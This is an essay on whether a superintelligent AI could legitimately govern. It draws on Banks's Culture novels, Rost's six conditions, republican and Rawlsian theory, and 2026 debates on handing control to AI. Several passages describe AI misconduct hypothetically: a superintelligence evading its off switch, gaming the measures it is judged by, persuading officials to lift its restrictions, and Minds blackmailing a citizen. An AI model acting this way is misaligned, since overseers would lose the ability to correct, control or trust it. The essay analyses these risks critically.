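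Gurgeh's story is stronger evidence, at least of what the Minds are willing to do to an individual. A drone tempts him to cheat at a game, then blackmails him into a mission for Special Circumstances, Contact's secret branch. At the end, the narrator turns out to be another drone on the mission and says it had posed as the blackmailer. Norman warns that this narrator is unreliable. But if the narrator is telling the truth, Special Circumstances created Gurgeh's bad options and let him think he was choosing freely between them.

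Defenders of the Culture can reply that what the novels leave out proves nothing. Banks wrote about a tiny number of people, mostly on dangerous missions, so he may have omitted any number of rebels, cults and enormous families. If one citizen in a hundred were a dangerous psychopath and the books described a hundred citizens picked at random, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them was a psychopath.

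The same reply also limits what defenders can claim, because silence about abuses does not show that there are none, and it does not explain away Gurgeh's blackmail. The case for general manipulation is weak, but people's happiness is poor evidence that they are well governed if the government helped decide what would make them happy. For example, a housing system could reduce complaints by persuading families to want smaller flats.

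### Leaving

The freedom to leave is central to the favourable reading because people can use it without understanding the Minds. Someone who dislikes the results can go, and if many people do, everyone else can see that something is wrong, even if nobody can say what it is.

Banks uses similar signals elsewhere. People in the Culture can change sex at will, so if society treated one sex better, more and more people would switch to it, making the unfairness obvious. If most people chose to spend their time drugged, it would show that ordinary life had become too unpleasant or dull.

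He also argues that states would find breakaway groups much harder to control in space. A state can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but ships and habitats in space can move away, and most could survive on their own. When the Culture voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, the minority declared itself neutral and split off with its ships and habitats. Many members of this Peace faction never came back. The forum writer conscious bob, replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's critical essay *Amputation of Destiny*, points out that people join and leave the Culture all the time.

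The Peace faction left the Culture to avoid a war, but it took its Minds along, so its members still lived under the care of greater minds. A person who leaves alone for another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology. The Culture's Contact section supervises their arrival so that they do not have too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. The person therefore gives up the Minds' help but remains partly subject to the Minds' power.

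People also need somewhere to go if they are to leave. The Culture shares its galaxy with other civilisations, but a system that governed the whole Earth would leave people no alternative. Children cannot leave on their own, and adults may stay because their friends do. If the Minds shape what people want, the people with most reason to leave may never think of leaving.

A city could offer a modest version of exit without asking anyone to move. Suppose that 2,000 families apply for 1,000 flats, and the city lets officials, rather than its AI system, allocate 100 of them to families who prefer a human decision. If 200 families choose the officials, both groups have two families for each flat. If 600 do, the officials have six families for each flat and the system has fewer than two, so many families might go back to the system for the better odds. The city could make the odds equal again by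 giving the officials 300 flats. The number of families who still chose the officials would give some indication of trust in the system, though some would choose them only because they expected the system to refuse them.

### Children, patients and pets

People already accept care from those who know much more than they do. Whether such care is a good model for life under the Minds depends on what the person or animal receiving it can do in response.

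| Receiving care | Can come to understand the carer? | Can refuse? | Can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Usually, by growing up | A little at first, then more | Yes, as an adult |
| Patient | In principle, by studying medicine | Yes, if conscious and competent | Yes, often to another surgeon |
| Pet | No | Only in small ways | Rarely, and often for a worse life |
| Culture citizen | No | Usually | Yes, but without the technology |

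Parents can reasonably make a three-year-old take medicine that the child does not understand. This is acceptable partly because it is temporary. The child will one day be able to judge whether the parents were right, and good parents try to prepare the child to manage without them. The Minds do not prepare people to take over from them. Some citizens have their personalities copied into AIs, but Banks presents this as a way of facing death rather than of growing up.

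A patient might never understand an operation, but other surgeons do and can spot a bad one. The patient and the surgeon usually both want the patient to get well, and the patient goes home afterwards. Because a patient under anaesthetic can neither refuse nor leave, it matters a great deal that they agreed beforehand. People born in the Culture were never asked to agree, and their care lasts for life.

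Pets are the closest comparison for how little the Culture's citizens can understand the Minds that govern them. A dog cannot work out why its owner takes it to the vet, and it is happy at home partly because breeders spent many generations selecting dogs that liked living with people. Citizens of the Culture, with their altered genes and designed language, are in a somewhat similar position. But pets have protectors who understand their owners. A neighbour who hears a dog howling can call an inspector, who can take the dog away. In the Culture, only another Mind could fully understand what a Mind had done, and the Grey Area, a Mind that reads people's thoughts without their consent, faces no punishment beyond unpopularity.

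Unlike pets, Culture citizens can argue, vote, move to another Orbital and tell a Mind to stop listening to them. Jacobs thinks that the Minds obey such requests, at least for a while, though the citizens have no way to check. This is another example of domination, because their privacy depends on the Minds' permission.

"Passenger" seems the fairest of Banks's three words. Passengers do not steer the ship or understand its engines, but they can choose a ship and get off at the next port. The comparison holds as long as there are other ships and ports and people can still manage on shore.

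### When nothing depends on people

According to *Consider Phlebas*, the Culture could itself meet every desire except "the urge not to feel useless". Contact's work with less advanced civilisations satisfies that urge, although most citizens only hear about it. Heath doubts that anything within the Culture could satisfy it. Once machines do all the work, everything people do becomes a hobby, and he argues that hobbies cannot give life meaning because nothing would change if a person stopped.

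Heath concludes that the Culture finds its purpose in making other societies like itself, which is also how it spreads. Jacobs similarly concludes that "Utopia requires enemies". The Culture's war with the Idirans caused 851.4 billion casualties, and Heath thinks it was so destructive because each side threatened the other's sense of purpose.

A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Trying to defeat the Culture would be like trying to eradicate a meme* (2018) objects that Special Circumstances aims to reduce suffering and that the Culture does not much care who joins. Banks writes in his notes that Contact tries not to turn other societies into small copies of the Culture, which supports this. But a character in *Use of Weapons* (1990) suspects that the Culture wants its machines to run every civilisation. Even if the Culture's motives are good, the Chelgrian war shows the danger of people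 finding their purpose in improving strangers' lives.

Heath's claim about hobbies is too strong. Friendship is optional too, but a friend would notice if it stopped. Before the concert on Masaq', people who could have a perfect simulation at home want real seats so much that they trade favours for tickets, and even invite people they can't stand to dinner. The composer, Ziller, asks the Hub whether it could write music as good as his, and it says it could. It compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain and finds people who came by aircraft having a picnic at the top. People in the Culture still climb mountains, just as people still play chess and Go against one another although programs play better.

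Skills that people learn mainly for their results, such as allocating flats, are more likely to disappear. Suppose a city has forty housing officials and one retires each year. If the city stops hiring when it adopts the AI system, twenty officials will be left after twenty years, badly out of practice, and none after forty. Families could then no longer ask for a human decision, and nobody could take over if the city wanted to abandon the system.

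Banks suggests letting people supervise the machines as much as they want. That might make them feel useful, but if a machine quietly corrects every error, people will know that their work does not matter, and they will not learn much from it. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem when they train surgeons. They let trainees operate under supervision, although an experienced surgeon might do better, because otherwise there would be no experienced surgeons later. Letting officials allocate some of a city's flats would likewise maintain their skills, but some families might get worse decisions.

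The habit of governing could fade too. Gurgeh says of life in the Culture, "We don't matter, so we're safe". Banks wrote that a planned economy needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens in choosing goals and designing the plans. By this standard, the Culture does only moderately well. Its people voted on a matter as serious as whether to fight the Idirans. But Special Circumstances, which sent Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, kept the empire secret from most citizens, so they could not vote on what to do about it.

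They learn little about hard choices from most of their other votes, because the Minds can give nearly everyone what they need. A frail pensioner and a family with a newborn would both get homes, so nobody would have to choose between them. That is clearly better than having one flat for two households, but a real system would probably start governing while flats were still scarce, when people would most need practice at deciding whose need comes first.

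## Whether a superintelligent authority could be legitimate

People born in the Culture live under the Minds without having agreed to it. A real public could decide beforehand how much power to give a superintelligence and keep the right to take that power back. In April 2026, Rost examined whether such an arrangement could be legitimate, meaning that the system would have a right to rule as well as the power and skill to do so.

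### A mandate that people can end

Rost's test case is a superintelligence with one job, defined by a constitution. It might watch for threats to human survival, check whether countries comply with a treaty, or deal with problems that governments fail to solve together. National and local governments keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost does not recommend this arrangement.

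The test has six conditions, which Rost draws from political theory and AI safety research. A proposal that fails any of them is inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible claim to the right to rule | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Open reasoning, a duty to justify decisions, and penalties for doing badly | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
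| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and direct what the system does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Resilience | Government carries on if the system breaks down | Structural failure that better design might repair |

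Subsidiarity fails structurally, meaning it would fail however engineers built the system, because a system that does its job well attracts more work. Legislatures that see it succeed may give it further tasks, each time legally. In an emergency it may exceed its mandate, and if it succeeds, people will probably approve afterwards. Its task also overlaps with others. A system that allocates flats, for example, could correctly report that bus routes affect which flats suit which families.

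Rost thinks better design might repair this failure, because an independent court could enforce the boundary. Europe's experience is not very encouraging. National parliaments can object that a draft EU law deals with something countries should decide for themselves, and in 2012 twelve of them did, enough to force a review for the first time. The rules still allowed the European Commission to go ahead after the review. It withdrew the draft, but said this was because member governments did not support it.

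Rost discusses corrigibility by comparison with Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. None of these constraints would restrain a superintelligence. If it could get round its off switch, people could shut it down only if it let them.

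### Three checks with one weak point

Governments already delegate power to experts whom most voters cannot follow. Elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries let an independent central bank control monetary policy. Rost describes three checks on such a bank: it publishes the minutes of its meetings, its leaders have to justify their decisions to the legislature, and politicians can eventually appoint new leaders.

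Each check can work when another fails. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the bank's leaders with help from staff economists. If the leaders' answers are evasive, legislators can still see whether inflation is near its target, and politicians can choose someone else when the post falls vacant.

Suppose that each check misses one bad decision in ten (the numbers are invented). If the checks miss different decisions, independently of one another, the share that gets past all three is

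0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that a superintelligence sets policy and that one bad decision in ten is beyond its overseers' understanding. They cannot see the mistake in the minutes, cannot tell that the testimony is wrong and have no reason to replace the system. All three checks miss the same decisions, so at least one bad decision in ten gets through, a hundred times as many as before. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together for the same reason, because each depends on people being able to judge the system for themselves.

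How well people can judge a superintelligent authority by its results depends on its job. Anyone can compare inflation with a target, so people could fault a superintelligence that kept missing its target even if nobody understood how it made its decisions. Rost replies that people may see a result and still be unable to tell what caused it. That is a serious problem for a system that manages relations between countries, but a smaller one for a system that handles planning applications for garden sheds.

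### Reasons that others could accept

Rost's conclusion about legitimacy relies mainly on Rawls's idea of public reason. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) argues that because free people will always disagree about religion and morality, when they settle fundamental political questions they owe one another reasons that do not depend on accepting one side's whole view of life.

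In Rawls's account, officials use political power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for using it are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might accept those reasons. Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553. Rawls remarks that Servetus could understand the reformer John Calvin's reason for wanting to burn him, but could not reasonably accept it as a free and equal citizen.

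A justification has to be both understandable and acceptable. If citizens cannot understand the reasons for a decision, they cannot judge whether to accept them. Ministers who cannot follow the reasons either can hardly be sincere when they defend the decision by calling those reasons sufficient.

A minister could instead give a reason that everyone can follow, such as "This system allocates flats better than we did, and here are the results." Rawls allows arguments from "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". He also limits public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so officials do not have to defend every routine decision in this way. Voters could pass a housing law, for reasons they understood, that lets the system choose tenants.

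This defence works as long as people choose the aims and the system carries them out. It is much weaker if the system also ranks basic values. Rawls is confident that people would notice an unreasonable ranking, because institutions are open to view and their mistakes and gaps will come to light. But nobody would notice if the ranking were spread over thousands of interacting considerations. By Rawls's standard, Rost's verdict therefore seems too harsh for an AI that only administers a housing law, but right for one that decides whether the old or the young have the stronger claim to a home.

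### What makes the expert the boss

Even if everyone agreed that an AI system knew best, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that this gave it the right to rule. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) calls the mistake of moving directly from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy" and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than a patient about the patient's heart, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

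Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other basis. Estlund proposes that the justification for authority must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious points of view don't qualify. Religion shows why expertise often fails this test. If one religion is true, its believers may know best how people should live. Everyone else can still reasonably doubt it, so the believers' knowledge does not entitle them to rule.

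Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan debated in Cato Unbound whether a panel of economists should be able to review what majorities decide. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund wrote that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a good answer, but "because I know best" is not one. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds a good deal better than "because there are more of us".

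Caplan has a point, since the size of a majority does not explain its authority either. Estlund instead compares democracy's authority to a jury's. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner because the jailer thinks the jury was wrong. The verdict binds the jailer partly because trials are much better than chance at identifying the guilty, and because every reasonable person can see that they are. Tossing a coin would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would feel bound by the result. Estlund thinks democracy likewise has to be the most accurate of the methods that all reasonable people could accept, though it need not be the most accurate method overall.

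This may leave more room for AI than Rost suggests. Estlund allows that some people may know best, but denies that all reasonable people could accept their claim to know. Hardly anyone now doubts that chess programs are better than people at chess. If a system correctly predicted for twenty years which bridges would fail, doubting its expertise on bridges might become unreasonable. But no record of correct predictions could settle whether a pensioner or a family with a newborn should get the last flat, and reasonable people would still doubt any claim to know the answer.

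Estlund also holds that people can be under an authority they never agreed to if refusing would have been wrong. A defender of AI rule could argue that it would be wrong to refuse a system that reliably prevented famines. For Estlund, however, such an argument depends on benefits that are recognisable from all qualified points of view, so it could not appeal to benefits that only the system could identify.

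The political scientist Robert Dahl made a different case against guardianship, his term for rule by those who know best. The best-known version is Plato's proposal that philosophers should govern. In Rost's summary, Dahl objects that guardians would need knowledge and virtue that people practically never have, and that no identifiable group has shown that it has them. A well-meaning superintelligence might have both. Much of Dahl's objection would then disappear, and opponents of AI rule would need an argument like Estlund's, which applies even to perfect guardians. People would still have to find out whether a particular system had the required knowledge and virtue.

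### Obeying an authority because it helps

The most promising basis for an AI's legitimacy is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify anyone in subjecting their will to someone else's. He answers that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out two main conditions for legitimate authority. First, people must do better at acting on their own reasons by following the authority than by working things out themselves. Second, getting the right answer on the matter in question must be more important than deciding for oneself.

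A landlord has good reason to keep her building safe. If she would make it safer by obeying a fire inspector than by trusting her own judgment, and it is not important that she choose the fire doors herself, the inspector has authority over her about fire doors. The inspector's order then replaces her own weighing of the arguments. If she treated it as one more argument to weigh, she would lose the benefit of asking someone who knows better. An AI system that picked better husbands than people do would not have this kind of authority over whom to marry, because it matters a great deal that people choose their husbands themselves.

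The landlord does not have to understand the inspector's reasoning, so a system could meet both conditions even if people could not understand it. Its authority would also vary by subject, so it might have authority over building permits but not over schools.

However, Raz adds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can. It may be unclear what the right reasons recommend, and there may be no common scale for comparing a better result with the value of deciding for oneself. A tenants' association might know that the system would run its building 5% more cheaply and still be unable to tell whether the saving was worth giving up its monthly meeting.

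### How many decisions a record needs

When people cannot follow an authority's reasoning, they have to judge it mainly by its track record. Suppose a city wants to know whether an AI system is better than its officials at approving building permits. Unknown to the city, 99% of the system's decisions are good, compared with 98% of the officials' decisions. The city randomly assigns applications to the system or the officials and counts the good decisions each makes.

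Luck could produce a gap in either direction, so the city needs enough cases to make a mistaken conclusion unlikely. A common standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of finding one that exists. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of good decisions, the number of cases for each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

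The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets measure how much luck affects the results, and the last part makes n larger when the two rates are close together. For 99% and 98%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

A city that handles 5,000 permits a year could therefore finish the comparison in about a year, plus the time it takes for bad decisions to show. It could keep checking afterwards by leaving a tenth of the permits to officials. They would decide 500 a year and need about 1,625 for the same standard of proof, which would take a little over three years. That would suit a mandate renewed every four years.

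A much better system would be easier to recognise. If only 90% of the officials' decisions were good, about 100 cases on each side would be enough. But the city would need about 23,500 cases on each side to tell 99.9% from 99.8%, so the comparison becomes harder as both sides improve.

These figures assume that the decisions are comparable and that the mistakes are independent. Neither assumption holds for a choice such as whether to abolish one chamber of parliament. A country makes that choice once, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Even if there were one comparable constitutional choice every year, with people making half of them and the system making the other half, the full comparison would take about 4,600 years.

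Rost's example of watching for threats to human survival has the same problem, because a system that has watched for ten years without a catastrophe may have been lucky or unnecessary. Rost concludes that the system may have to be limited to a domain where people can judge the results. That is sensible, but it would rule out many of the jobs people might most want a superintelligence to do.

A good average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose that one of the system's decisions in 10,000 causes a building to collapse. The chance that this never happens in 2,300 permits is

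0.9999²³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79

so a dangerous system would usually get through the trial with a clean record. The city could inspect the designs for weak points instead of waiting for buildings to fall down, but only if it knew what to look for.

### Who measures the results

The record also depends on what people count. Suppose the city treats a permit as bad if a neighbour complains within a year. Of the system's decisions, 5% are bad, but four-fifths of those affect streets where people rarely complain. The city therefore records only about 1% as bad and concludes that the system is right 99% of the time. If officials are right 98% of the time and neighbours always complain about their bad decisions, the city will choose the system, even though it makes more bad decisions than the officials do.

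Rost warns that a superintelligence could foresee and influence the measures by which people judge it. Even a well-meaning system might do this, without intending to deceive anyone, if the city had told it to aim for fewer complaints. It would then look more successful as it got better at avoiding complaints. The city could make this harder by switching to surprise inspections or by repeatedly changing what it measured.

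Rost thinks the deeper difficulty is that someone has to decide whether a measure captures what people care about. The system may understand this better than anyone, so people would have to rely on it to tell them how to judge its work. They would not have to rely on it much for building safety, because most people can agree that a collapsed balcony is bad. But they might have nobody else to ask whether a country's children were growing up to be good citizens.

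Even a reliable record might not give a ruler legitimate authority. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Stephen Darwall argues that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man might do best to follow all of a friend's financial advice, but she would still have no right to his obedience and no right to punish him for buying the wrong shares. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* similarly argues that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If these criticisms are right, the permit trial would show that the city was wise to use the system, but the right to enforce the system's decisions would have to come from the city's voters.

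### Power that nobody uses

A voter might be satisfied with all this and still be uneasy about how much a kind ruler could do. Romans of the republic called the relationship between a master and a slave *dominatio*, even if the master let the slave do as he liked. The political philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere at will in their choices. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, and deceiving the person about it.

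Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker speaks freely, but only because the employer allows it. For Pettit, people are free when the law and social pressure protect their basic liberties well enough for them to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A family that wants to criticise an AI housing system in the newspaper is in the worker's position if the system could move them to the bottom of the waiting list. Even if the system would never do so, the family is safe only because it doesn't use that power.

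A state can take away people's homes and money, but according to Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, it does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling those in power. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, also by Pettit, explains that it is enough for citizens to share equally in imposing a discipline on what the state does in their name. They do not all have to consent, and the people do not have to give the orders.

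A superintelligent administrator could meet that standard, since voters could set its rules, overturn its decisions and end its mandate. Rost objects that voters may be unable to use these powers in practice. People who cannot tell when a decision is arbitrary will not know when to overturn it, and a city whose last housing official has retired cannot easily end the mandate. When a human institution dominates people, they can replace its officials or restrict its powers, but Rost thinks these remedies no longer work when the problem is the gap in ability between the administrator and the people it governs.

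This seems partly right, because intelligence alone does not give a system power over others. A system that can only approve or refuse applications to build sheds, under a law it cannot change, has little power over anyone's freedom of speech, however clever it is. But a clever enough system might be able to persuade officials to lift the restrictions on it. For Pettit, that ability would be a problem even if the system had no wish to use it.

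It also matters who holds the power. In Pettit's account, only an agent that knows it can interfere can dominate anyone. If an AI system is not an agent in this sense, the family may instead be under the power of whoever runs it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, objects more narrowly to ranking below another person. Kolodny thinks calling an individual inferior to a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. By the same reasoning, being ruled by a machine might not make anyone inferior, and some people could prefer it for that reason. They would have less reason to prefer it if a few engineers controlled the machine or if only a few officials were allowed to question it.

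### Human governments fall short too

Hardly any existing government would pass all six of Rost's conditions. The Wisconsin judges in Loomis's case approved a risk score they did not understand. Critics of the European Commission complain that voters have no effective way to oppose its policies. The Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis to make the financial system safer, cannot enforce its recommendations. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that no state could satisfy Pettit's standard, because a people strong enough to control the state would also have the power to dominate every individual in it. Lovett and Pettit reject that argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

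Rost admits that human institutions do not meet the conditions perfectly. A related objection is that a superintelligence was bound to fail the test, since the conditions come from theories about people governing people. Rost answers that not everything fails the conditions. For example, central banks do well on accountability, while emergency powers do badly on corrigibility.

The answer is weaker than it looks because Rost examines central banks for accountability, the Commission for non-domination and so on, but does not test any one institution against all six conditions. If failing one condition is enough to make a proposal inadequate, much of modern government is inadequate too. The conditions are more useful for comparing alternatives than for deciding whether a proposal passes. A city should compare an AI housing system with its actual housing office, which may be slow and biased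 and may favour officials' relatives.

Such a comparison might well favour the AI on several conditions, but it would still have to account for how failures combine. A clerk can notice when a mayor favours relatives in allocating flats, whereas there may be nobody who can notice the mistakes of a system that people cannot understand.

### Several AIs watching one another

Other AI systems might catch mistakes that people cannot. Rost proposes a single superintelligence because that is the simplest case, but suspects that any workable version would need several, with different aims, checking one another. The government could then carry on if one broke down.

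Suppose three separately built systems each approve one in every 100 unsafe buildings, and a building needs approval from all three. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one unsafe building in a million. But if a tenth of each system's mistakes come from a shared flaw, such as the same false soil surveys, all three will approve at least one in 1,000, a thousand times as many. A fourth system trained on the same surveys would share those mistakes, so a city would do better to pay for new surveys.

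Requiring agreement can also block safe buildings. If each system wrongly refuses one safe building in 100, the three together could refuse almost 3%. That may be worth it to avoid collapses. The rule also has the great advantage that people can apply it without understanding the systems' reasons, because they only have to know whether all three agreed. The rule works because there is a safe default, which is not to build. In a famine or a war, doing nothing until three systems agree might be the most dangerous choice.

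Several systems could also reduce domination, because none could act at will. But they would not give people control. A medieval peasant could benefit when two lords kept each other in check, but he governed neither. Nor would adding systems help a citizen who asked for reasons, since each system's opinion would be incomprehensible. To satisfy Pettit, people would need powers of their own, such as the right to decide which systems take part and to dismiss all of them at once.

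### Whether a good summary is enough

Perhaps Rawls asks only for an explanation that people can understand, and a superintelligence should be good at writing those. Abiri supports part of this, citing research showing that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they receive reasons they can understand. But Abiri considers a system legitimate if the people under it widely believe that its power is rightful, whereas Rawls and Estlund are concerned with whether that belief would be justified.

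Abiri also thinks that explanations and good results are not enough to make an authority legitimate. Social media gave far more people a way to be heard, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should decide what everyone sees. Meta set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned opinions. This may make the company apply its rules more fairly, but it does not justify Meta making them in the first place. Abiri therefore wants bodies that the public already recognises to write the rules for powerful AI systems, in a form that people are used to. A city council that openly debated and passed the rules for its housing system would have a better claim to authority than a company whose system sent out well-written refusals.

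An authority can also convince the public that it has a right to rule more easily than it can gain that right. A superintelligence might be able to write to each refused family in whatever terms would make them feel fairly treated. Nearly everyone might then accept its authority, including people with good grounds to object. This could happen even if every letter were honest, because the system could choose which true things to mention.

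Suppose the summary is faithful and omits nothing a family might want to dispute. Rawls describes public justification as "argument addressed to others", which moves from premises they could accept to a conclusion they could accept. A summary meets this standard if it contains enough of the argument for people to reach the conclusion themselves, but in that case people could follow the decision after all. If it contains only the main themes, people still have to trust the system for the rest. For building permits, 2,300 comparable decisions might give them good grounds for that trust, but for a new constitution they would have only the summary.

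A superintelligence could still propose the new constitution. Suppose it recommended abolishing one chamber of parliament and gave voters a short argument for doing so, but warned that they could not follow any argument that included its main reasons. If the short argument convinced voters, they could adopt the change for reasons of their own, and the change would get its authority from them. If it did not convince them, Rawls's standard would give them no grounds for adopting the change, even if the system was right.

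## The 2026 dispute over handing government to AI

In the last months of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued openly about whether humanity should accept handover, which means giving AI systems lasting control over collective decisions. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species.

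### From a guardian to a god

Critics keep answering the essay *Against Against Handover* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander. He treats the state as a service that might be automated like any other, and offers five versions of handover, from "Kemalist AI" to "God".

The first name recalls Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and forced out elected governments several times. An AI modelled on that army would leave ordinary politics to voters and step in only to defend a fixed core. On most days nobody would notice it, but it would make the final decision about what threatened the core.

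In the "God" version, the AI decides everything. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes Alexander's proposal that if people build a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, they should let it choose humanity's direction as well as its own. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo tentatively thinks Alexander prefers this version.

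Calling the state a service is reasonable for part of what it does. Someone renewing a passport hardly cares whether a clerk or a program handles it. But the state also decides what people owe one another, which a service doesn't usually do. A city that gives its last flat to a pensioner rather than a family with a newborn has settled a dispute between them, and the family can't switch to another provider.

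The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is much more detailed. Its scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, and each checks that the other complies. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on alignment. The average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, partly through a "Citizen's Dividend", and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans do paid work.

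Alexander wrote part of the scenario, which *Introducing Plan A* describes as a "wish list". Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover available. The group that wrote it gives it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with one member, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks it would carry roughly a 15% risk of catastrophe even if everyone followed it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. Anyone who accepts that will mainly ask when and on what terms superintelligence should arrive.

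### The people who would live under it

Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when someone who builds AI at a large company said that rule by an AI god was not his preferred outcome. He saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo was struck by how casually he said it. In the hopeful version of this future, people are comfortable but no longer decide where their civilisation goes. Teslo can't see what democracy would mean there, how people would still be useful to one another, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

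People could in principle vote to hand government to AI, but opinion polls suggest that Americans would vote against it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies call success.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
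| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With a sample of this size, chance would typically shift each figure by only about two points, so it does not explain these majorities. The wording of the questions matters more, since two questions about a world run by AI produced results eight points apart. At least 9% of respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject a world run by superintelligent AI, perhaps because they were unsure what it would be like.

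Nobody has lived in such a world, so opinions could change. If an AI system governed one city well for twenty years, people elsewhere might start to want one too. Unlike an ordinary election, though, a vote for handover would bind people not yet born. The voters could consent for themselves, but hardly for later generations, who would be like the citizens of Banks's Culture, who never agreed to live under the Minds. If later generations could end the arrangement, they would still have the final say, and it would be closer to Rost's renewable mandate than to a handover.

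People might also want a say before anyone builds such a system. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with the AI companies' aim of replacing people with machines, because nobody voted for that aim. His argument doesn't show that an AI government would be bad, but a company that built one without asking the public would have a weak case for saying that the public could always refuse it.

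### Whose wishes it would carry out

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) writes, "I do not consent". Zhou, whose daughter was about to be born, had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI risk until then. His main argument is that a superintelligence could not carry out humanity's wishes because humanity has no single set of wishes. He describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills that compete for control. He argues that permanent peace among them would require some to lose permanently, and that the losers would be right to object.

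Some alignment researchers have hoped that an AI could follow people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhou denies that anyone has one. Conitzer's ants raised a similar doubt about what wiser versions of a creature would want. Even without any such guesswork, a city can lack a single will although all its voters know their own minds. Suppose that three equally large groups rank who should get new flats first:

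| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Pensioners | Families | Students |
| Group B | Families | Students | Pensioners |
| Group C | Students | Pensioners | Families |

Two-thirds of the voters would put pensioners ahead of families, two-thirds would put families ahead of students, and two-thirds would put students ahead of pensioners. Whichever group the city houses first, most voters would prefer a particular other group. A superintelligence could not discover which group the city wanted to put first, because the rankings don't determine one, so it would have to choose.

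Human governments also have to choose which group to put first. But people who lose an election can campaign, make alliances and try again, while under a permanent ruler they could only hope that it changed its mind. The example supports Zhou's point about permanent losers, but not his broader claim that nobody with absolute power could produce a good outcome. Families and students might both do better under a kind AI that always put pensioners first than under an incompetent council that put each group first in turn.

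Zhou also describes an AI ability that would make such a ruler harder to oppose. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 often identifies him as the author when he gives it his unpublished essays, or as few as ten or twelve of his messages. Scott's villagers could still graze their animals where no forester was looking, but an AI government with this ability could identify the writer of an anonymous letter criticising it.

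### What the company leaders said

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, once argued that people should stop demanding complete explanations of AI. He calls the belief that a handover is coming a "silent consensus" and says it is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome a handover. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected Ball's description.

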